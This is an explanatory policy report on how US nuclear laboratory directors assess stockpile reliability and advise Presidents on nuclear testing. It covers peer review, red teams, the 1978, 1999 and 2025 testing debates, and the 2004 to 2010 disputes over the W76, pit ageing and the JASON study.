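Military planners need a single reliability figure for each weapon type. Los Alamos and Livermore supply an estimate for the nuclear explosive package. Sandia estimates the reliability of the other components, many of which it can test in quantity, and combines the two estimates into an overall figure. NNSA issued these figures twice a year when GAO studied the process, and the laboratories repeated the latest ones in their technical reports.

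The estimate for the explosive package is harder to justify. Officials at both design laboratories told GAO that they did not combine their margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the package would work. An advisory council to NNSA had seen no evidence of any method for doing so, even in principle. Presumably experts use their judgment to get from a set of comfortable margins to a probability.

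The same reliability figure can also describe very different risks. The National Academies' reviewers imagined a weapon type in which loose manufacturing makes 10 percent of the weapons fail. A commander who sends two of them to a target has a 99 percent chance that at least one works. In their other example, all the weapons are nearly identical, but scientists are unsure about a property of the material and think there is a 10 percent chance that every weapon fails, so sending a second weapon does not help. Both weapon types could appear in a table as 90 percent reliable, so a director who wants to inform the President has to explain where the doubt comes from.

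### Red teams and the rival laboratory

A laboratory that judges its own designs may overlook an assumption that all its staff share. The red teams are one defense against this. They read the drafts and questioned the people responsible for the technical work. GAO learned that red team members could interview laboratory employees without telling management in advance. Some members were retired employees, who had less reason to worry about their careers.

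The red teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments or gather data. They could tell a director that a claim lacked support, but could not test whether it was true. Los Alamos sent the red teams' findings to the director and senior weapons managers, while Livermore and Sandia shared them more widely with the staff. Wider sharing probably makes a criticism harder to ignore, because more people will notice if nobody answers it.

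The law gives dual validation teams access to all surveillance and underground test data for their own calculations and experiments. A separate provision of the U.S. Code requires NNSA to plan for each laboratory to have full access to weapons data for peer review.

A team from the rival laboratory simulates a warhead with its own computer codes and models. Similar answers from different methods give both laboratories more reason to believe the results, and if the answers differ, the teams try to find out why. In the mid-1990s, separate teams spent years reexamining the W76 in a similar way, but the laboratories dropped that approach for smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. The newer arrangement grew out of a 2008 initiative by NNSA and the directors of the two design laboratories, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security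 Laboratories* (2015).

In 2020 four Livermore teams assessed Los Alamos weapons, one each for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. They gave preliminary findings to the Los Alamos technical staff in April and briefed the director in August. They delivered their written reports in December, more than two months after the director signed the letter. The director therefore has to summarize the rival laboratory's work from a briefing.

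The director also chooses the issues that the rival team examines, and the team reports straight to the director. Current and former directors told the National Academies that this privacy was a strength. No funding decision depends on the review, so neither laboratory wins or loses, and the scientists can speak freely. An earlier competition to design a replacement warhead gives some support to the directors' view. Los Alamos and Livermore criticized each other's designs in a large meeting with their government customers, which improved both designs but left lasting ill feeling between the laboratories and mistrust of NNSA.

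Privacy could let a director choose comfortable questions or play down an unwelcome answer. Playing down an answer is harder because the letter must summarize the results. The rival team would know if the summary was misleading, and its own director reports to the same Secretary.

All of this depends on the two laboratories approaching problems differently. The National Academies heard concerns that the laboratories were growing more alike as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share codes and methods. Sharing saves money and can spread good ideas, but if both laboratories use the same flawed code, they will agree on a wrong answer. The National Academies recommended that the laboratories keep independent design capabilities and continue to use different approaches.

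No other American laboratory has Sandia's range of expertise in nonnuclear weapon components, so Sandia relies more on its own reviewers. They once missed a mathematical error in the safety system of a weapon's arming and firing components. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment found it, although he had not worked on weapons systems. In another case, someone with experience of nuclear fuel but not of weapons suggested a better way to study ageing plutonium, and both design laboratories adopted it.

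The National Academies' reviewers of QMU concluded that an outside body could examine the laboratories' approach but could not carry out its own analysis of their results. The people with the necessary expertise mostly work in nuclear weapons science, or used to. The reviewers preferred closer checking between the laboratories, provided that it did not dilute each laboratory's responsibility for its own assessment. By fiscal year 2025, Livermore and Los Alamos were conducting a formal, comprehensive peer review of each other's weapons as part of the annual assessment, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Deterrence* (2026).

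### The commander's advisers

The STRATCOM commander's advisory panel meets for about a week each June with the laboratories, NNSA, the military services and the project officers. The advisers send their questions in advance. For the 2006 cycle, they asked NNSA how it planned to make up for shortfalls in surveillance testing, and asked Los Alamos and Livermore about progress on a study of how long plutonium lasts.

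The advisers then tell the commander how confident they are in each weapon and whether it warrants a return to testing. They also point out where they disagree with the laboratories or NNSA. Their report also goes to the Defense and Energy Departments, so officials there can see any disagreement even if the commander does not pass it on. The commander's own report states whether confidence in each weapon type has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

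This check is broader than the rival laboratory's but less deep. The advisers review every weapon type each year, but according to the National Academies, they do not go into the technical depth of a true peer review. Many of them used to work at the weapons laboratories, and much of what they know comes from the laboratories' briefings. The advisers and the commander can still disagree with the laboratories. In the 2005 cycle, the commander and the laboratory directors differed over the long-term need for nuclear testing.

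### Where influence could enter

NNSA officials see the technical reports well before the directors sign their letters. In the 2005 and 2006 cycles, officials throughout the agency reviewed drafts of the reports and commented on their accuracy. An official who disliked a gloomy passage could question it then, and staff who depend on NNSA for funding might soften it. The director might then write a milder letter without knowing that the report had changed, and the rule that letters be passed on unaltered would not prevent this.

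An official who tried this would risk discovery, because the other two laboratories and the military project officers read the same drafts, and the red team can ask the authors about them in private. GAO's account contains no evidence that anyone has exploited this weakness, but Congress had asked GAO only to describe the process, and the auditors did not investigate whether NNSA's comments had ever changed a conclusion.

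NNSA also tells the laboratories what the technical reports must contain and warns them not to use the reports to advocate for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. The warning is reasonable, since a laboratory that finds a gap in its knowledge may also receive the money to fill it. But an overly cautious manager might leave out an equipment shortage that weakened the assessment. The laboratories still wrote about the Pantex backlog, so the warning does not seem to have silenced them on that subject.

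NNSA gives the directors much more freedom than it gives their staff. Each letter must cover the topics required by law, but the director decides how to organize it and what else to include. The Los Alamos director, for example, usually adds a discussion of the surveillance program. A director who learns that a warning was dropped from a technical report can include it in the letter.

The last chance to influence the assessment comes when the Nuclear Weapons Council writes the executive summary. The head of NNSA and the STRATCOM commander sit on the Council, but GAO's list of members did not include the laboratory directors. Military officers and civilian officials agree on a text, which a more senior committee and then the full Council review. GAO reported that these reviews also address "policy concerns". The summary goes on top of the letters, so a busy reader will see it first. The Council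 could play down a director's warning by mentioning it only briefly and late in the summary, without changing the director's letter.

Some readers may depend on the summary more than others. In the 2005 and 2006 cycles, the three directors and senior NNSA officials briefed the Secretary of Energy at length before he signed the joint letter to the President. The Secretary of Defense received no formal briefing and relied on his staff to tell him of any problems.

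GAO's findings about the 2005 summary are reassuring. The Council reported in it that the Los Alamos and Livermore directors disagreed about whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the directors and the STRATCOM commander differed over future testing. The Council submitted the summary in March 2006, a month before GAO began its review, so it was not writing for the auditors. Congressional staff and a former National Security Council official said that the summary helped them spot issues and compare conclusions from year to year. But NNSA and laboratory officials questioned whether it was worth more than five months' work, and one laboratory official complained that it repeated technical details without putting them in context.

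### When a test cannot wait

The laboratories would raise an urgent need for a nuclear test without waiting for the annual letters. Officials told GAO that before suggesting a test, they would consider replacing a component, refurbishing the weapon, retiring some of the weapons, or asking the military to accept an exception to its requirements. If none of these worked, preparing an underground test could take 18 months or more, according to a Defense Department official. That is longer than an assessment cycle, so the President would probably receive at least one set of annual letters between the decision to test and the test itself.

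## Directors' advice on nuclear testing in 1978, 1999 and 2025

Laboratory directors advised Presidents on nuclear testing long before the law required them to write about it every year. In 1978 two of them urged President Carter not to ban all tests. President Clinton later signed a test ban treaty, and in 1999 all three directors testified about it six days before the Senate rejected it. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons, which surprised officials at NNSA.

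The annual letters did not exist in 1978 and the recent ones are classified, so most of the evidence of the directors' advice comes from testimony, press statements and other people's accounts.

### Agnew and Batzel against a test ban

Carter was the first President after the partial test ban of 1963 to make a serious attempt at a comprehensive one, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. His ban would have ended the underground explosions that the laboratories still carried out regularly. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, argued against it to Carter.

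Three other weapons experts disagreed and wrote to Carter that the country could keep its stockpile reliable without nuclear tests. Norris Bradbury had run Los Alamos for 25 years before Agnew took over, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division, and Richard Garwin had helped design the first hydrogen bomb.

The laboratories and the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which campaigned for arms control, disagreed partly about what the tests were for. The laboratories argued that a ban would harm reliability testing. FAS called this argument "most misleading" because the country had done little reliability testing and needed little. It thought a ban would mainly slow the design of new weapons, which it welcomed because the Soviet laboratories would be slowed too. It accused the American laboratories' leaders of institutional blindness for seeing no benefit in a ban.

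Later claims about the test record give each side some support. Senator Jesse Helms, who opposed the 1999 treaty, told the Senate that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed further nuclear tests to resolve problems, and that in three quarters of those cases only testing had revealed the problem (Congressional Record, 1999). But Kidder (1987), in *Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons*, reviewed a decade of tests and concluded that a high degree of confidence in the existing stockpile was justified. The laboratories may have rarely exploded a weapon just to check that it still worked, yet still needed explosions to find and repair faults in particular designs. Carter had to judge how often such faults would appear in future and whether engineers could fix them without nuclear tests.

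Agnew and Batzel seem to have been candid, since they advised a President who wanted a test ban against it. They were less independent, because a ban would have stopped work that their laboratories existed to do, although that does not make their technical argument wrong. Bradbury and Mark no longer had a laboratory to protect, and Garwin had spent most of his career at IBM. But people who have left a laboratory may know less about the current condition of its weapons, and they can have political preferences of their own.

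It is hard to tell how much the directors influenced Carter. His administration kept negotiating with the Soviet Union and Britain until 1980 but never concluded a treaty. In *Banning nuclear tests*, an article about Carter's "cold feet", Kincade gives several reasons. One is that the debate had moved from whether the United States could verify a ban to whether its own stockpile would stay reliable, which was the directors' subject. Others are doubts that the Senate would approve a treaty and vigorous lobbying by opponents of constraints on the military. The directors probably strengthened the case against the ban, but Carter might have failed to get one anyway.

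Carter heard the opposing technical view because three people wrote to him. No law required the directors to tell him that other experts disagreed. Today a President should at least learn of disagreements within the laboratories from the red team summaries in the directors' annual letters, but retired scientists who disagree would still have to write to the President themselves.

### Three directors before the Senate

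In early 1998 the Clinton administration secured the directors' support for its test ban treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong*. On October 7, 1999, the directors had to explain the extent of that support at a hearing on whether the Stockpile Stewardship Program could verify the safety and reliability of the weapons under the treaty (Senate Armed Services Committee, 1999). They appeared on the same panel as Energy Secretary Bill Richardson, who supported the treaty. The committee scheduled a closed session afterward, so senators may have heard more than the public record contains.

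Paul Robinson of Sandia gave the testimony least comfortable for the administration. In *Statement of C. Paul Robinson, Director, Sandia National Laboratories*, Robinson (1999) told senators that the directors' testimony was "traditionally never vetted in advance" and that his remarks were his own. He said engineers would prefer to test any complex device, and that giving up nuclear tests meant living with uncertainty. Stewardship might replace testing, he said, but nobody could guarantee that it would succeed, or even that the laboratories could prove it had.

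The directors had called stewardship the best way to maintain the weapons without nuclear explosions. Robinson now described that endorsement as "in some sense a tautology", because officials had told the directors to consider only options without testing. An adviser can answer such a narrow question honestly and still leave a misleading impression, especially if politicians repeat the answer without mentioning the question.

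Robinson also described how the White House had won the directors over in 1995. Officials asked what it would take to get them "on-board" and offered the safeguards one by one. The most important was Safeguard F, the promised way out of the treaty. Robinson said the directors had accepted the ban only with the safeguards, and that any account of their support that left out this condition was "incomplete and misleading". He added that some people in the administration had not been careful about this.

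Robinson doubted that the government would honor the safeguards. The Energy Department and White House officials who had negotiated them had all left their posts, and budget officials answered the laboratories' requests by saying that everyone needed more money. After the 1963 treaty, he said, the budget for staying ready to resume the banned tests had fallen by about half each year. He very much doubted that future directors could certify the stockpile if the laboratories' skills and facilities declined in the same way.

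Bruce Tarter of Livermore was more hopeful. In *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Tarter, 1999), he wrote that a strongly supported program had "an excellent chance" of success but was "not a sure thing". The laboratories had seen no signs of catastrophic ageing in the weapons. His main worry was time. Many of the scientists with experience of nuclear tests would leave within a decade, and before then they had to help build the new tools and train their successors. Every year, the program had received less money than it requested. Recruiting good scientists had also become harder after a year of headlines about spying and plans for polygraph tests.

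John Browne of Los Alamos said in *Maintaining America's Nuclear Deterrent via Stockpile Stewardship* (1999) that he was confident a "fully supported and sustained program" could maintain the deterrent without nuclear tests. But he said several trends were reducing his confidence each year. Budgets fell short of plans, inspectors were finding more problems, and the laboratories had more work than they had expected. Los Alamos had already faced several problems that designers in earlier years would probably have settled with a nuclear test, though it had resolved them all without one.

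Browne also acknowledged that the laboratories did not know whether the plutonium core of a weapon would deteriorate gradually, which would leave time to replace it, or fail within a short period in many weapons at once. He said there was no definitive answer yet about what evidence should be the "tripwire" for a director to recommend a test. Without a tripwire, an assessment that no test is needed depends heavily on how much doubt the director personally tolerates.

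The three directors agreed that the weapons were safe and reliable in 1999, that stewardship could probably keep them so, and that success would require steady funding. They differed over how long the new tools would take. When the committee's chairman, John Warner, asked for an estimate, Browne said the laboratories would be in the best position between 2005 and 2010, and Tarter agreed. Robinson guessed 10 to 20 years.

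Robinson went further into policy than the other two. He argued that nobody could verify a ban on very small nuclear explosions. He said the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it obeyed the treaty while other countries secretly tested below the level that monitors could detect. Robinson knew the subject because he had negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear testing, but verification had little to do with whether American weapons worked. Tarter kept more strictly to his role and told the senators that judging the treaty was their job.

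### The letters behind the testimony

When the directors testified, they had just sent their fourth set of annual letters to the Secretaries. Robinson told the committee that Sandia's letter contained "somewhat less than a full report" of its yearly review. The letter was meant to report whether the laboratory had found a problem that required a nuclear test, and in four years it had found none.

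Such a letter could be accurate and still omit most of what worried the directors. Browne's confidence was falling, Tarter had trouble recruiting and Robinson had doubts about future budgets, but all three could still truthfully say that no test was necessary. The letters may have discussed these worries anyway, but outsiders cannot check. Directors later had to judge whether their scientific tools were adequate, which made it harder to send only the reassuring answer.

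Robinson asked Congress to write into law a 1995 agreement between the White House and the directors that Congress would see the yearly reports, including any minority reports. Senator Joseph Biden's amendment would have done much of this, but it failed along with the treaty the following week.

### How both sides used the testimony

Senator Carl Levin, a Democrat, sought a clear endorsement at the hearing. He asked Robinson whether he was on board "in terms of this treaty" with the safeguards in place. In the transcript that Biden read to the Senate the next day, Robinson replied that he was on board with stewardship and would accept it as a substitute for nuclear tests in certifying weapons, but he did not mention the treaty. Tarter said he was willing to rely on stewardship if he could rely on Safeguard F. Browne agreed, provided the laboratories also received sustained resources.

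The debate in the Congressional Record shows how easily each side found support in the directors' testimony. Senator Jeff Sessions, a Republican, emphasized that the directors could not be sure stewardship would work, and cited a New York Times headline about the test ban impairing nuclear arms safety. Warner read out the directors' estimates of when the new tools would be ready. Biden answered with Levin's questions from later in the hearing and told his colleagues to read the whole transcript. He also pointed out that the laboratories were already using stewardship to solve problems, before all the supercomputers had arrived.

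To support that point, Biden read a 1997 letter from Siegfried Hecker, then the director of Los Alamos. Hecker wrote that his laboratory had found several problems since 1992 that it would once have addressed with a nuclear test. It had instead solved them with calculations, experiments and old test data, and Livermore had checked the work. Biden presented this as evidence that stewardship worked. In the same debate, Helms used similar facts to argue that the laboratories still needed tests.

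Sessions argued that a reluctant endorsement from the directors should worry senators, because they "work for the President" and the Energy Secretary was testifying at the same hearing. Biden replied that he hoped nobody was suggesting the directors would change their testimony to please the President. He also believed, correctly, that they had employers outside the government. A Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Sandia, and the University of California ran Livermore.

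Sessions's argument has some merit, because advisers are usually more believable when they tell their superiors something unwelcome, and Robinson had corrected the administration's account of his views at the same hearing as the Energy Secretary. But the directors' doubts, though candid, also partly served their interests, because every doubt was a reason to fund the laboratories. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, described the stewardship program as the price the administration had paid for the laboratories' support.

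The day after the hearing, the Energy Department issued a press release in the directors' names. Biden guessed that coverage in the New York Times had prompted it. In *Joint Statement by Three Nuclear Weapons Laboratory Directors*, Robinson, Browne and Tarter (1999) insisted that they had been consistent. They said that the stockpile was safe, that no guarantee was possible, and that a fully supported stewardship program would let them maintain the deterrent without testing.

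The statement's main sentence repeats Browne's testimony almost word for word, including the condition about support, so it was not a retraction. But it omits the trends lowering his confidence, which Browne had described immediately afterward. Nothing shows that the department pressed for the omission, and the three directors may simply have limited a short joint text to what they all agreed on. Even so, a reader of the press release would have thought the directors more comfortable than they had sounded the day before.

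### Whether the testimony defeated the treaty

The treaty's supporters needed 67 votes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*, so 34 senators could block it. In April, Senator Jon Kyl had started thinking about how to organize opponents, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Right Thing for Our Country*. By the end of September, a week before the directors testified, he and his allies had 42 Republicans pledged to vote no. On October 8, Helms told the Senate that Clinton had acknowledged not having the votes.

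The testimony therefore cannot explain why the treaty fell short of two thirds, but it may help explain why the treaty did not win even a simple majority. Fifty-one senators voted against it, nine more than had promised to. The testimony also gave opponents, most of whom had already decided, a respectable technical reason for voting no. They could cite three weapons scientists instead of party loyalty or dislike of Clinton.

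The vote did not lead to new tests either. Afterward Warner said that "there is no technical urgency" to resume testing, as the State Department's International Information Programs reported, and other opponents supported keeping the moratorium. The two sides had never really disputed the directors' finding that no test was necessary at the time. They disagreed about whether that finding justified a permanent promise not to test, and the directors could offer only an educated guess on that question.

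### Trump's order of October 2025

On October 29, 2025, Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Department of War, his administration's name for the Department of Defense, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". CNN reported that he posted this minutes before he was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Korea. Sources told CNN that the announcement caused confusion inside NNSA, and one said nobody had expected it.

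It was not clear whether Trump had ordered nuclear explosions, which the United States had not carried out since 1992. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*, an analysis from CISAC, Stanford University's arms control center, points out that NNSA would run any nuclear test, not the department that Trump had instructed. The military conducts flight tests of the missiles that carry the warheads, so the order would make more sense if it was about missiles. Trump gave other countries' testing programs as his reason, but no country had carried out a confirmed nuclear explosion since North Korea in 2017.

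On November 2, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told Fox News that he thought the order meant "system tests" and "noncritical explosions", not nuclear explosions (Fortune, 2025). CISAC took him to mean subcritical experiments, in which scientists use chemical explosives to shock plutonium without producing any nuclear yield. The laboratories had been doing such experiments in Nevada since the 1990s, and Livermore carried out its third and fourth in the year before the Senate hearing. If Wright's interpretation was correct, the order did not require any change in testing policy.

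It is less certain that Wright was speaking for Trump. In an interview recorded on October 31 and broadcast on the same day as Wright's remarks, Trump repeated that he wanted to resume nuclear testing. CISAC presumed that Wright had checked with the White House before speaking. Three days later, though, McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Order to ‘Start’ Nuclear Testing Raises Questions for DOE* that Trump had still not specified what kind of testing he wanted. Later in November, CNN reported that Energy Department officials planned to meet with the White House, hoping to steer Trump away from explosive tests and give him an opportunity to align himself with NNSA's approach. They would hardly have needed such a meeting if Trump had already settled on Wright's interpretation.

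### The directors' letters and the order

Sandia's director signed her 2025 letter, which had to include an answer on testing, more than five weeks before Trump's post. But the Secretaries had until February 1, 2026, to send him the 2025 letters, so he may not have seen her answer when he posted. The 2024 letters should have reached him by February 1, 2025, in his second week in office.

Outsiders can only infer what the directors answered. The officials' efforts to avoid explosive tests suggest that no director called for one in a letter, since a Secretary who had received such a letter would have had little reason to describe the order as he did. The moratorium also suggests this. A director might still have listed a test that was unnecessary but "might have value", and only the letters' few readers would know.

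Even a very clear letter might have made little difference to Trump's announcement, because it would have dealt with problems in American weapons and Trump was concerned with what other countries were doing. A President who wants to match a rival or send a signal can accept the directors' assessment and still order a test. CNN noted that Trump had the authority to order one if he disagreed with the nuclear experts.

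The President seems, at least at first, to have bypassed the agency that would have to carry out a test, since it apparently learned of his announcement from his post. The officials gave their advice afterward, in private. NNSA declined to comment on any meeting where they did so, so the public cannot judge how candid they were. The laboratory directors' role is also unclear.

The officials also had an institutional interest in their advice. NNSA runs the stewardship program, and a need for explosive tests would cast doubt on three decades of its work. In 2025 its officials argued for continuing to rely on that program, just as the laboratory directors in 1978 had argued for continuing the nuclear tests that their own laboratories carried out. Both groups may still have been right about the weapons.

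Whether the advice changed Trump's decision depends on what he had decided. If he wanted nuclear explosions, the Energy Department may have talked him out of them, or reinterpreted his order so that it required none. If he meant missile flights or subcritical experiments, there was nothing to reverse. GAO still treated the moratorium as current policy in 2026. An underground test ordered in October 2025 might not have been ready before April 2027 anyway, because preparation takes 18 months or more.

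## Disputes over the directors' judgment and interests, 2004 to 2010

The main objection to copying the laboratory letters is that the directors judge their own institutions' work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore designed the nuclear explosive packages that their directors assess. Directors have an incentive to understate problems, which protects their laboratory's reputation, and an incentive to exaggerate them, which can bring it more money. Between 2004 and 2010, critics accused the laboratories of hiding a weakness in one warhead and later accused their directors of exaggerating the problems of the whole stockpile.

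### Employers and fees

The directors work for the contractors that run the laboratories, not for the government. An Energy Secretary who wants to dismiss a director over a letter has to go through the contractor, which makes it harder to do so quickly or quietly.

But the contractor's fee depends partly on the grade that NNSA gives its work each year. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2007 Annual Performance Evaluation and Appraisal* (2007) describes how this worked at Livermore in the last year that the University of California ran the laboratory alone. The university assessed itself against ten objectives. The first, warhead certification, included the annual assessment. NNSA's site office then checked the university's claims and set the ratings, which were "Outstanding" for the laboratory's mission and "Good" for its operations.

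NNSA's comments on the assessment were mostly about timeliness and method. It praised Livermore for finishing on time or early and within budget, briefing the STRATCOM commander's advisers well, and leading the way in explaining margins and uncertainties in its technical reports. It criticized the laboratory for being slow to replace one kind of chart with something more informative. These comments do not reward Livermore for reaching welcome conclusions. Still, an official who wanted to punish an unwelcome assessment could mark the laboratory down for lateness or poor presentation, and the contractor would find that hard to contest.

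The contractor at Los Alamos earned 81 percent of the available award fee for fiscal year 2007, 88 percent for 2008 and 90 percent for 2009. NNSA also extended the contract by a year, to September 2015, according to the blog post *2009 performance review gives LANS, LLC 90% of available award fee* (2009). The extension may well have mattered more than a few percentage points of the award fee, since it brought another year of fees. A director therefore has less reason than a political appointee to fear sudden dismissal, and more reason to keep NNSA satisfied from year to year.

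### Doubts about the W76

Critics suspected Los Alamos of overconfidence because of the W76, a submarine missile warhead. They worried that its radiation case, the shell around the explosive package, might break up too soon. The weapon fails unless the case holds together for microseconds after the primary explodes, long enough for the primary's radiation to ignite the secondary.

Nuclear Weapon Archive, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, traces the dispute to a review of the W76 warhead in 1995 and 1996. Richard Morse, a physicist who had left Los Alamos in 1976, returned to take part. He began simulating the warhead and concluded that its margins were so thin that tiny manufacturing irregularities could cause damaging turbulence.

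Doubts about the W76 warhead became public in 2004, after weapons experts at a March meeting suggested that it might be unreliable. The Albuquerque Journal's coverage of the meeting drew one letter defending the warhead and another, from Morse, criticizing it. The New York Times covered the story in April 2005, as Arms Control Wonk's *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* (2005) recounts.

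Los Alamos gave its formal answer through the annual assessment, which few people could read. In February 2006 GAO still described the three laboratories as certifying to the President each year that the country did not need to resume underground testing. The critics made their case in newspapers. If the Los Alamos director discussed Morse's argument in his letter, he did so in secret, so the public had little basis for judging the dispute except the reputations of the people involved.

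Neither side could easily prove its point. Morse's result depended on simulations, and the computer codes of the time represented some physical processes only crudely. Los Alamos could cite past nuclear tests as evidence that the design worked, but a few successful tests could not easily rule out a fault that depended on small differences between production units. The laboratory had at least let a skeptic into its review, and his findings there started the public debate.

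JASON is an independent group of scientists who advise the government, often on classified questions. Its *Lifetime Extension Program (LEP)* (2009) found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to any deployed warhead's certification. However, it also reported that the military requirements for some warheads had changed so that those warheads could stay certified. The requirements changed because of a better understanding of how the weapons had performed from the start, not because of ageing.

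JASON did not name these warheads in its public summary, so the remark does not prove Morse right. It does make his kind of complaint more plausible, because it means scientists found shortfalls that some designs had from the beginning. It also shows a limit of the annual letters. After the military changes a requirement, a director can truthfully write that the warhead meets its requirements, but a President would need to know about the change to understand that statement properly.

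### How long plutonium lasts

The dispute over plutonium tested whether the laboratories would report good news that might mean less work for them. Every American warhead contains a pit, the plutonium core of the primary. The plutonium's radioactive decay slowly damages the metal. The United States had closed its pit factory in Colorado in 1989, so rapid ageing would have been a strong argument for building another.

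The Bush administration also used plutonium ageing to justify rebuilding the weapons complex and the arsenal. Its plans included the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a program to redesign warheads so that they would be easier to make and to certify without testing. The laboratories stood to gain from this work, and Livermore and Sandia won the competition to design the first warhead. An estimate that pits had short lifetimes would have suited both the laboratories and NNSA.

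After five years of study, Los Alamos and Livermore estimated in 2006 that most plutonium pits in most weapon types would last at least 85 years, according to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). The Arms Control Association's *New Reasons to Reject New Warheads* pointed out that this was about twice the previous official estimate. Congress had required JASON to review the work, and JASON concluded that most types had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the rest, the laboratories had proposed remedies or were already applying them.

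*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of JASON's review, described three lines of evidence. The laboratories reexamined old nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages. They experimented on aged plutonium, including samples spiked with plutonium-238, which decays quickly and so speeds up the damage. They also simulated how a primary would behave as its plutonium changed. One early fear was that radiation would fill the metal with tiny cavities and make it swell, as happens to some materials in reactors, but the laboratories found no sign of this in aged pit plutonium.

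They estimated a lifetime from this evidence by comparing margins with uncertainties. Ageing reduces a weapon's margin, and the uncertainty grows with time because nobody knows exactly how fast this happens. The pit reaches the end of its life when the margin no longer exceeds the uncertainty. The margin starts at M and shrinks by an estimated S a year. The uncertainty starts at U and grows by E a year, where E is the possible error in S. If the two sources of error simply add up, the lifetime is (M − U) / (S + E).

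JASON warned that when the starting margin is only slightly larger than the uncertainty, the estimated lifetime depends on how the laboratory combines the errors. In an invented example, a weapon has a margin of 12 and an uncertainty of 10, and it loses 0.05 of margin a year, give or take 0.05. Adding the errors gives a lifetime of 20 years. Treating them as independent and taking the square root of the sum of their squares, the usual statistical rule, gives about 37 years. The choice matters much less for a weapon with a starting margin of 40, where the two methods give 300 and 375 years.

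This was a practical problem, because GAO found in 2006 that Los Alamos and Livermore calculated and combined uncertainties in different ways. JASON's most urgent recommendation was to have the existing estimates peer reviewed within weeks, because several weapon types needed more detailed analysis. The laboratories had largely done this by the time JASON published its report. JASON also praised their caution in treating changes in the metal's strength, but noted that they had not yet accounted for possibly larger effects in the opposite direction.

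According to the Arms Control Association, the estimate of long pit lifetimes weakened the administration's case for the replacement warhead, which rested largely on the country's inability to remake old pits. NNSA did not visibly punish the laboratories for the estimate. In its 2007 appraisal of Livermore, NNSA praised the laboratory for both completing the pit study and winning the replacement warhead competition. This is the best evidence from the period that laboratories can report a finding against their own interests, although a slanted estimate would have been risky because Congress had ordered an outside review.

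Later work has mostly supported the long estimate. In 2012 Livermore researchers reported that plutonium in pits was stable for at least 150 years, according to the Los Alamos Study Group (2012), a campaign group that monitors the laboratories. JASON was more cautious in a 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON knew of no impending problem, but it wrote that studies of ageing had not been "sufficiently prioritized over the past decade" and urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) reported that some ageing effects had appeared since 2010, but that they were gradual and did not cast doubt on current weapons performance.

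### The 2009 JASON study and the letters to Turner

The replacement warhead was also behind the dispute of 2009 and 2010. According to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*, a House subcommittee wanted to know how the replacement compared with the laboratories' existing approach of refurbishing old warheads to extend their lives. JASON answered, in the unclassified summary that the subcommittee released on November 19, 2009, that similar refurbishment could extend the warheads' lives for decades "with no anticipated loss in confidence".

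Opponents of new warheads were delighted with the study. Two analysts at FAS called it "an unambiguous rejection" of claims by NNSA, the laboratories and others that warheads would have to be replaced to remain reliable in the future. NNSA said that some findings gave a different impression when read apart from the classified report. Michael Turner, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, was also unhappy with how people were interpreting the study, and in December he asked the three laboratory directors for their views.

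The directors replied in January 2010, and Turner published their letters on March 25, shortly before a hearing on the nuclear budget. Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos agreed with JASON in general but said people had misinterpreted certain findings. According to Lugo's *Lab Chiefs Question JASON Study Summary*, George Miller of Livermore went further, writing that without the fuller classified discussion, JASON's findings on the warheads' future "understate, in my view, the challenges and risks" of keeping them safe and reliable.

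Turner's press release made the directors sound more united than they were by attributing Miller's criticism to "the lab directors" and leaving out the words "in my view". The Los Alamos Study Group's *Labs Strike Back at Efforts to Halt Nuclear Warhead Innovation* (2010) includes the release as an appendix and describes the third letter, by Thomas Hunter of Sandia, as little more than a clarification. Hunter pointed out that JASON's findings did not apply directly to the nonnuclear components Sandia was responsible for. Turner did publish the letters in full, so readers could compare them with his summary.

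Even so, people disagreed about what the letters meant. Turner thought the directors had said that current methods could not sustain the weapons for decades. Arms Control Association's *National Lab Directors Respond to JASON Report* argued that no director had contradicted JASON's main finding or called new designs or nuclear tests necessary for confidence in the stockpile.

Much of the disagreement was about what the country should want from its warheads. JASON's conclusion concerned keeping the existing weapons reliable. Anastasio also wanted insensitive high explosive, which is harder to set off by accident, in every primary, as well as security features inside the nuclear components and much larger performance margins. JASON had found that building such security features into missile warheads would require reused or replacement components. Refurbishment might therefore be enough for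 a President who wanted only reliability, but not for one who also wanted these improvements. A director can say what the improvements would take, but whether they are worth the money is a political question. The Los Alamos Study Group complained that the letters made the technical and political questions almost impossible to separate.

The group also accused the directors of lobbying for money and trying to influence the administration's coming review of nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association, more mildly, saw an "institutional motivation to secure additional resources". The accusation is plausible, because work at the directors' own laboratories could reduce almost every risk they described. But JASON, which had no laboratory to fund, had raised some of the same concerns. It had reported that the inspection program was "becoming inadequate" and that instability in the wider stewardship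 program threatened its continued success. All three directors endorsed these findings.

### Confidence and the budget in 2010

After January the directors became more positive, at least in public, as funding increased. In February the Obama administration requested $7 billion for weapons activities in fiscal year 2011, almost 10 percent more than the previous year. On April 6 it published its nuclear policy review and committed a further $5 billion over five years. Three days later the directors said in a joint statement that the new policy, which ruled out further nuclear testing, would let them manage the stockpile "with an acceptable level of risk".

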